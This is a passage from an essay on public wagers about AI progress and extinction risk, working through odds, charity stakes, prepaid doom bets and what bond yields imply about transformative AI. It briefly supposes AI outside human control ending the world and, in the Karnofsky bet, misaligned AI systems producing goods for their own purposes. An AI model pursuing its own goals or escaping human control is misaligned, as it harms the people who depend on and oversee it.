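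Kapor thought a machine couldn't imitate someone convincingly without a body and human experience. Two hours gives a judge time to probe for such experience, so his bet tests that claim better than a five-minute version would. But a machine could still learn to describe a childhood it never had, and the two sides would then disagree about whether it had needed human experience to do so.

### Ten tasks and a panel of judges

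Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic about today's AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they tried to avoid narrow tests by choosing ten broad tasks. They agree that doing eight of the ten would be strong evidence that AI had become general. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

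At these 10:1 odds, Brundage is betting that AI will succeed, risking $20,000 to win $2,000. To break even on average, he needs AI to have about a 91% chance (20,000 / 22,000), so Marcus could expect to profit even if he thought the chance was 90%. Marcus and Brundage added a note telling readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which reflect Brundage's confidence. In January 2025, forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. If they are right, his expected loss is more than $16,000.

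Brundage has less than $20,000 at stake. He and Marcus have each promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charity. Suppose Brundage would have given the $20,000 away anyway, and thinks a dollar does 80% as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own. Losing would then cost him the equivalent of $4,000, and winning would gain him the equivalent of $400. He would still need a 91% chance of winning to break even. If he liked both charities equally, he would have nothing at stake.

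The tasks vary widely in difficulty. Four are things an ordinary adult can do, such as following the plot of a new film. Two are tasks for an expert, such as writing a legal brief without inventing cases. Four are at the limit of human ability: writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

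The six easier tasks and the proofs make only seven of the ten, so Brundage can't win unless AI also produces the book, the screenplay or the discovery. One reader said that these three verged on superintelligence and that Marcus had got a good deal. If AI does only seven, Marcus will win, although many people would say that AI had become general.

A panel that both men agree on will decide the bet. The judges may consult anyone and take months, and they can count a task as done if AI could do it at modest cost, even if no company has tried. This avoids the problem Barnett mentioned, where a bet depends on whether anyone publishes a result. But it leaves a lot to the judges' opinion, since there is no standard test for a Pulitzer-worthy book. The task about proofs needed changing after Litt raised concerns. AI would now have to convert 20 out of 20 papers, using only material that existing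 libraries of formal mathematics cover or that takes a limited amount of extra reading. The bettors had not yet set that limit.

An outside panel is still better than a judge with an interest in the result. Litt was to judge his own bet and Caplan grades the exams in his, though both have so far been fair, even against their own interest. Under the 2022 offer, if the parties disagreed about whether the dishwashing robot qualified, they would have asked the first author of the robot's paper, and most inventors would say yes. Kapor and Kurzweil handled this better by giving each side one of the three places on the committee that runs their test, and the third to the foundation that hosts the bet.

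AI companies also have a financial interest. In the comments on the Annals bet, one trader was wary of betting because anyone who appears to make a large advance in AI stands to gain hundreds of billions of dollars. A company might announce a result as autonomous without mentioning how much its mathematicians had helped, and a judge who saw only the finished paper couldn't easily tell.

The table lists the bets with the side that expected slower progress first, and gives thresholds in brackets.

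| Slower side v. faster side | What AI had to do | Stakes, in the same order | Result | Did it settle the dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy v. McCarthy and others, 1968 | Beat Levy in a chess match by 1978 | £1,250 in all | Levy won | Yes, for those ten years |
| Kapor v. Kurzweil, 2002 | Pass a long Turing test by the end of 2029 | $10,000 v. $10,000 (50%) | Open | – |
| Christiano v. Yudkowsky, 2022 | Win olympiad gold by 2025 | No money | Happened in 2025 | No, weak evidence about sudden jumps |
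| Barnett and Besiroglu v. Tomás B., 2022 | Reach two of seven milestones before 2026 | $500 v. $500 (50%) | Slower side conceded in 2023 | No, the milestones were too easy |
| Barnett and Besiroglu v. Helm-Burger, 2022 | Reach two of the same seven before 2030 | $500 v. $1,500 (75%) | Slower side conceded in 2023 | No, Barnett had expected to lose |
| Vitor v. Alexander, 2022 | Draw three of five scenes correctly by June 2025 | $100 | Alexander claimed a win in 2022, withdrew it, and claimed again in 2025 | Partly, since pictures improved but the reason is unclear |
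| Atwood v. Carmack, 2022 | Drive anywhere without a human by 2030 | $10,000 | Open | – |
| Caplan v. Barnett, 2023 | Earn top grades on Caplan's exams by 2029 | Cash | Open, but Caplan expects to lose | – |
| Marcus v. Brundage, 2024 | Do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $2,000 v. $20,000 (91%) | Open | – |
| Litt v. Besiroglu, 2025 | Write Annals-quality number theory papers by March 2030 | $750 v. $250 (25%) | Litt conceded in 2026 | On speed, but not on whether AI surpasses top mathematicians |

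### Why the famous bets are a poor sample

Since 2022, the side expecting faster progress has done very well in this table. But the optimist can win a bet as soon as AI reaches the milestone, while the sceptic usually has to wait until the deadline.

Suppose people made 100 such bets at the start of 2022, all with deadlines at the end of 2029, and AI will reach the milestone in half of them, at an even pace. By the end of 2026, five of the eight years have passed, and optimists have won about 31 bets. Sceptics have won none, because no deadline has passed, so the record is 31 to 0 even though the final score will be 50 to 50. Early concessions by sceptics such as Litt add to the imbalance. An optimist could concede early too, but has more reason to wait, because a breakthrough might still come in the last month.

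The choice of subject also favours optimists. Bettors need milestones that they can check, so they often choose exams, benchmarks and mathematics. But clear right answers also help developers train AI, because a computer can mark millions of attempts automatically. AI therefore tends to reach easily checked milestones sooner than others. After the Riemann proof, Understanding AI suggested that models could end up solving the hardest problems in mathematics but struggling to plan a wedding, the kind of task that few people bet on. Marcus and Brundage also left out physical tasks, partly so that their bet wouldn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and the only milestone that Barnett still defended was the robot.

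Companies repeatedly promised self-driving cars too early, but most of those promises came without a bet that an optimist could lose, and Carmack's bet on them still has years to run. A bet between Marcus and Nathan Young on Waymo and Tesla robotaxis was also open when eight forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet Gary Marcus vs Nathan Young* (2025) gave Marcus about a 66% chance of winning. The clearest loss for optimists is still Levy's victory over the chess program, almost half a century ago.

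Optimists have also avoided losses by turning down bets. In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against this in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and an investor raised the offer to $10 million. Musk didn't take the bet, and his forecast proved wrong.

Musk may also have missed a win. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) had made him an earlier offer. He would have won that bet if AI could do three of five tasks by 2029. Metaculus forecasters later gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would come before 2030, which seems to be the same condition. A list of bets leaves out both offers, though a full record of either side's accuracy would have to include them.

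As with Caplan's record, a count of wins means little without the odds. *A bet for Samo Burja* offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years. Someone who won eight of 11 bets on those terms would appear to have excellent judgement but would lose $2,200 overall.

The bettors also don't divide neatly into optimists and sceptics, because some bet on both sides. Besiroglu lost a bet by expecting slow progress and then won one by expecting fast progress. Barnett conceded the 2022 bet, in which he had also expected slow progress, while he was on course to beat Caplan by expecting fast progress. Their results are probably better evidence that people can learn from a losing bet than that either side was right all along.

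The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger gives a very different impression in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which grades what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only the forecast of olympiad gold had come true. The four misses included Musk's guess about 2025 and an old prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so this sample is biased against optimists, much as the list of famous bets is biased against sceptics.

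## Bets on outcomes that would change what money is worth

Nobody can collect on a bet that AI will wipe out humanity, because if the pessimist is right, both bettors are dead. A dollar is worth nothing after extinction, so m, the worth of a dollar if the event happens relative to its worth if it doesn't, is zero. A bettor should accept only if she thinks the probability of the event is above L / (L + mG). With m at zero, that threshold is 100% whatever the odds, so even someone who is 99% sure of extinction should turn the bet down. Bets on explosive growth have a milder version of this problem, because the winner can collect but may be so much richer by then that her winnings hardly matter.

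### Paying the pessimist first

Caplan's solution is for the optimist to pay in advance. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) sets out the first such bet. Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 2030. The bet counts the world as ended only if no biological humans are left on the Earth's surface. Caplan would officially win if some other disaster killed everyone, but he couldn't collect then either, so he says he would have accepted the same odds on extinction from any cause.

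Nobody else tried to make the same bet with Caplan for nine years, according to his *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). Then he paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who is very worried about AI. Colbourn will repay $500, also adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030.

Each bet works like a loan that the pessimist doesn't have to repay if humanity dies out. Let p be his probability of extinction and T the number of years until repayment. Let r be the highest real interest rate (the rate after inflation) that he would pay on a loan if he were sure of surviving. A dollar that he repays in T years then costs him 1 / (1 + r)^T of a dollar today. For each dollar he receives, he repays two with probability 1 − p, so he gains if

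1 > 2(1 − p) / (1 + r)^T, which means p > 1 − (1 + r)^T / 2.

The answer depends heavily on r, especially for the longer bet:

| Real interest rate (r) | Yudkowsky gains if p is above (13 years) | Colbourn gains if p is above (about 3.7 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | Gains at any p | 29% |
| 20% | Gains at any p | 2% |

At a real interest rate of 5%, Yudkowsky's bet was worth taking if he thought extinction was at least 6% likely, so his acceptance is weak evidence of how afraid he is. Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. Colbourn's threshold is much higher, at 40%. As a loan, his bet costs him about 21% a year on top of inflation.

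But an ordinary lender can't collect after extinction either. If Colbourn could borrow $250 at 5%, he would owe about $300 in 2030 rather than $500. That loan would be better for him than Caplan's bet whether he thought extinction was 1% or 99% likely. Accepting Caplan's terms makes financial sense only for someone who can't borrow at a lower rate.

Colbourn discussed other ways to borrow when he made a similar bet two years earlier. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, describes paying him €10,000 in return for €20,000 if humanity survives to the end of 2027. In the comments, Colbourn said he could get only loans backed by cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest. He said the rate might rise above 15% and he might lose his collateral. Even at 15%, if he borrowed $250 until 2030 he would repay about $420, less than the $500 in his bet with Caplan.

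Colbourn also had a motive besides money. He commented on Grilo's post that the bet would send a stronger signal if his opponent weren't part of effective altruism or worried about AI. Caplan, who says he scoffs at AI-driven extinction, is that kind of opponent. Yudkowsky had an odder reason. He made Caplan announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's amazing record of winning bets.

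Colbourn's statements show his beliefs more clearly than the bets do. Grilo quotes him as saying that AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. If he thought AGI was equally likely to arrive at any time in those five years, and that doom would follow at once, these figures imply about a 66% chance of extinction by the end of 2027.

### Default, small stakes and heavy borrowing

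The optimist loses his money if humanity dies out or the pessimist fails to pay. Grilo estimated that he could turn €10,000 into €12,000 by other means over the same period, so the bet was worthwhile if he could expect to get back at least 60% of the €20,000. The other 40% allows for both extinction and default. The terms would be acceptable both to someone who thought extinction impossible and default 35% likely and to someone who fully trusted Colbourn and thought extinction 35% likely.

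Someone who expects the world to end in 2029 has little reason to keep any money for 2030, so the risk of non-repayment is greater when the pessimist is sincere. A reader of Caplan's 2026 post asked why pessimists don't bet him much more. One answer is that few people would lend them much more without security. Reputation may be enough to make someone repay $500, but it would be a weak guarantee for $500,000. Someone who takes the pessimist's side and secretly doesn't intend to repay gains from the bet whatever he believes about AI.

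Caplan adds that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that they obviously would if they took their view seriously. How much they should borrow depends on how likely they think extinction is and on the interest rate. Suppose a woman earns the same amount in the four years before 2030 as in the four years after, and cares equally about every doubling of her spending. If she thinks extinction by 2030 is 40% likely and can borrow at no real interest, she should spend 25% more than she earns before 2030 and, if she survives, 25% less afterwards. At 5% real interest, she should overspend by only about 14% before 2030. On Caplan's terms, where she repays double, she shouldn't borrow at all. If she thinks extinction is 10% likely, she should overspend by only about 5%, even at no real interest.

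His point therefore has force only against people who are nearly certain of imminent doom. Anyone less sure has to plan for the chance of surviving with the debt. They can also cut their pension contributions or spend their savings, which is cheaper than borrowing and much harder for Caplan to notice. Some pessimists want to spend on prevention rather than enjoyment. Colbourn, for example, said he would give Grilo's money to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI.

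### When the winner is already rich

Prepayment is less useful for a bet on growth, where both sides expect to be alive when it settles. In the August 2026 bet, Albanie wins $4 for every $1 he risks if American output per person jumps 15% within a year. Suppose a dollar would be worth only a quarter as much to each bettor after such a boom. Albanie would then be risking $25,000 to win $100,000 that felt like $25,000, so he should accept only if he thinks the boom is more than 50% likely. His opponent, Ho, would be risking $100,000 that felt like $25,000 to win $25,000 at full value, so he should accept at any probability below 50%. If both thought a boom 45% likely, Ho would want the bet and Albanie would refuse it, although the written terms imply a probability of 20%.

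A quarter is probably too low an estimate of what a dollar will be worth to the bettor when the bet pays out. If a dollar's worth falls in proportion as people grow richer, a 15% rise in income cuts it to about 0.87, which raises the threshold from 20% to only 22%. Income would take about ten years of such growth to quadruple. A quarter does suit a bettor who owns a lot of AI stock, whose wealth could multiply before the boom shows up in GDP. A bettor who loses their job to AI could be in the programmer's position even in a booming economy, with a threshold of about 8%. An outsider who doesn't know the bettors' finances can't tell which figure applies.

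Adjusting the stakes for inflation doesn't help here, because it preserves what $100,000 will buy but not how much the winner will care about buying it.

MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or existential risk, so his own wealth after a boom matters less than what the charity could do with the money. If he would have given away the $10,000 anyway, m is how much good a donated dollar does after a boom relative to without one. A safety charity might have more urgent work after a boom. If a dollar did twice as much good then, his threshold would be 11%. But the money might come too late, or newly rich donors might already have paid for everything useful. If a dollar did only a quarter as much good, he would need to be more than 50% sure. Moll pays $40,000 if he loses, no matter who receives it, though he may mind less if he likes the charity.

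### Caplan's bets with Barnett and Karnofsky

Caplan tried a different remedy in his growth bet with Barnett, in which both men staked a fixed quantity of S&P 500 stock. Caplan explains in *Explosive Growth Bet* that if Barnett is right about growth, $2,000 "will be a trivial sum in 2043". The remedy works if share prices rise enough to offset the fall in the dollar's value. For example, if a boom makes the stock worth four times what it would otherwise have been, and a dollar worth a quarter as much, the threshold stays at 20%.

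Share prices might not rise that much, though. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that explosive growth would raise both companies' future profits and interest rates, and higher rates would make distant profits less valuable today. The second effect could be larger. New companies outside the index might also earn most of the profits.

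Caplan's later bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, covers both good and bad outcomes. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the economy dramatically but doesn't know in which direction. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, real gross world product is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. At these 5:1 odds, counting only the money, Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is 16.7%.

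The two ways of winning affect the value of money in opposite directions. Suppose world output would otherwise grow 3% a year, Karnofsky's income follows it, and a dollar is worth half as much to him when his income doubles. If he expected only a feast, he would need to think it about 31% likely for the bet to be worthwhile. If he expected only a famine, about 5% would be enough, because $5,000 would be worth much more to him then. The 5% figure assumes he could collect the money, but a disaster that halves world output might kill one of the bettors. Death cancels the payment, though the bet will still have an official winner.

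In one clause of the bet, Caplan makes himself the judge and promises to count production that official statistics miss. Karnofsky gives the example of misaligned AI systems that make huge amounts of stuff for their own purposes and leave humans alone. World output could then quadruple without making Karnofsky any richer, so $5,000 would matter to him as much as it does now.

Barnett and Karnofsky both bet against Caplan that dramatic change would come, but either could win while the other lost. If world output grew steadily at about 7.2% a year, it would quadruple in 20 years, and Karnofsky would win while Barnett lost. A single year of 30% growth in two otherwise ordinary decades would make Barnett the winner instead.

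### Whether people who fear AI should short the market

Cowen thinks these private bets matter much less than what people do with their savings. He has long called portfolios people's real bets, and in August 2026 he argued that people who fear AI should in some way be "short" if they expect disaster, meaning they should hold investments that gain when the market falls.

Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) quotes an objection from the journalist Tom Chivers. He expects AI to boost the economy enormously, so betting against the market would usually lose him money. He also sees some risk that AI kills everyone, which would make his winnings useless.

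Cowen replies that Chivers could keep his shares and also buy "out-of-the-money puts". These give him the right to sell shares at a set price far below today's, so they are cheap and pay only after a large fall. Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them. He thinks many, perhaps almost all, of the bad scenarios include a frightening period when the market has crashed but people are still alive to collect. If the worriers won't buy puts, he suspects that deep down they don't expect things to be so bad.

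Whether this argument applies to someone depends on how likely and how near she thinks extinction is. In an invented example, $5,000 of puts pays $100,000 if the market crashes within a year, so the puts break even at a 5% chance of a crash. The chance of an ordinary crash is 4%, and the difference is the seller's margin. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction over the next 20 years, and expects a crash first in half of those cases, adds only a quarter of a percentage point to the yearly chance of a crash. At 4.25%, she expects to lose $750 a year on the puts, so she can be sincerely afraid and still not buy them. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction in the next four years, on the same assumption about crashes, adds more than six points a year and expects to gain over $5,000, so Cowen's question is a fair one for her.

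Someone who buys put options to bet on a crash needs it to come before they expire. If it comes later, she loses what she paid for them. *The Economist*'s *Where America's most prominent short-sellers are placing their bets* interviewed three well-known investors who bet against companies, and all three said that nobody can predict when the market will turn.

Many people who expect powerful AI have invested in it instead. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* lists two common replies to questions like Cowen's. One is that believers did act, by buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and got rich. The other is that markets can't price an event nobody has seen before. Cowen finds neither convincing. He argues that shares tend to earn a normal return even for people who buy them for mistaken reasons, and that if markets underprice the danger, put options should be a bargain.

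Caplan had answered an earlier version of Cowen's challenge on Econlib (2021). Suppose you predict that unemployment will fall to 4%, and someone says you should therefore put all your money into shares. Investors may already expect that fall, in which case share prices reflect it and you have nothing to gain by buying. But you can still profit by betting against someone who disagrees with you, even if you know nothing about the market. One reader objected that if you know only what other investors know, winning the bet just shows that you found a sucker. Even if that's true, Cowen's inference fails, because someone can firmly believe what other investors believe and have no reason to trade.

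The podcaster Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, makes a related reply to Cowen. He says that if a "doomer" values the S&P 500 by adding up its future profits, and discounts them for delay and danger, the answer is about 20 times next year's expected earnings, which is roughly the actual price. A textbook formula shows how that could happen. The price divided by next year's earnings is roughly

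1 / (required return + yearly chance of extinction − growth of profits).

With a required return of 8%, no chance of extinction and 3% growth, this is 1 / 0.05, or 20. It is also 20 with the same required return, a 5% yearly chance of extinction and 8% growth. Someone who expects AI to be safe and growth to be modest could therefore agree on the price with someone who expects AI to be very profitable and very dangerous, and neither would have a reason to trade. Shapira seems less confident about bonds, since he called the next part of the episode "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me".

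### What interest rates say about AI

Interest rates look like a better test because fast growth and extinction should both push them the same way. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savers, borrowers have to offer more. In the simplest model, the real interest rate is

ρ + δ + γg,

where ρ is people's impatience, δ the yearly chance of extinction, g the growth rate of consumption, and γ a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1% and γ is 1, ordinary growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%. Growth of 30% would give 31%, and so would ordinary growth with a 28% yearly chance of extinction.

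Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries. They found that higher growth expectations went with higher long-term real rates. In an earlier forum essay, they noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. Someone who thinks the markets are wrong can bet on rising rates by selling long-term bonds short. Even if she expects AI to end the world, she can profit beforehand, because bond prices fall as soon as enough other investors agree with her. If the real rate on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end rises from 2% to 4%, the bond loses about 44% of its value.

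Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the signal is less simple, because economic growth can take different forms. If AI's main benefit were a cure for ageing that went on sale in 2040, for example, people might save more to buy it, which would lower interest rates.

Interest rates also depend on who receives the gains from AI. Maresca (2025) models a world in which people expect AI to replace human labour and the rich to control most of it. Everyone tries to build up wealth before that happens, which pushes one-year interest rates to 10–16%, against about 3% otherwise. In a second Maresca paper, reported by Blockworks, the safe interest rate instead falls almost to zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. In that kind of model, AI enriches people who own risky assets, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to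 have less to spend. An investor who was certain of explosive growth could therefore still not know whether to buy or sell bonds.

Actual bond prices have moved in the opposite direction from what the simple model predicted. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that long-term yields on American government bonds (the interest rates that bonds pay at their current price) fell by about 0.12 percentage points on average around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. They also showed that in their model nobody can distinguish "doom" from "bliss" by looking at asset prices, because an investor has no use for a bond payment if she is dead or already has everything she wants.

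The revised version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2026) covers 30 release dates up to December 2025. Yields again fall by about a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stay lower for about six weeks. The falls are concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Under the simple model, the average release either lowered the annual consumption growth investors expected by 0.049 percentage points or lowered the yearly chance they gave to doom or bliss by 0.098 percentage points.

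Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) presented the earlier results and answered its title question with "No". The July 2026 abstract concludes instead that investors may take the possibility seriously. The two readings can be reconciled. Government bond yields wouldn't react to a new chatbot if investors thought AI was irrelevant to the wider economy, but under the simple model, the fall in yields means investors lost faith in dramatic change. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields, such as Maresca's, or that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. They say their data can't show which explanation is right.

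In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth hadn't shown up in interest rates. Anyone who acted on those hopes by shorting long-term bonds around each release would have lost money on average, with the largest losses after the releases that made powerful AI look closest. When the yield on a ten-year bond falls by a tenth of a percentage point, its price rises by about 1%, which is a loss for the short seller.
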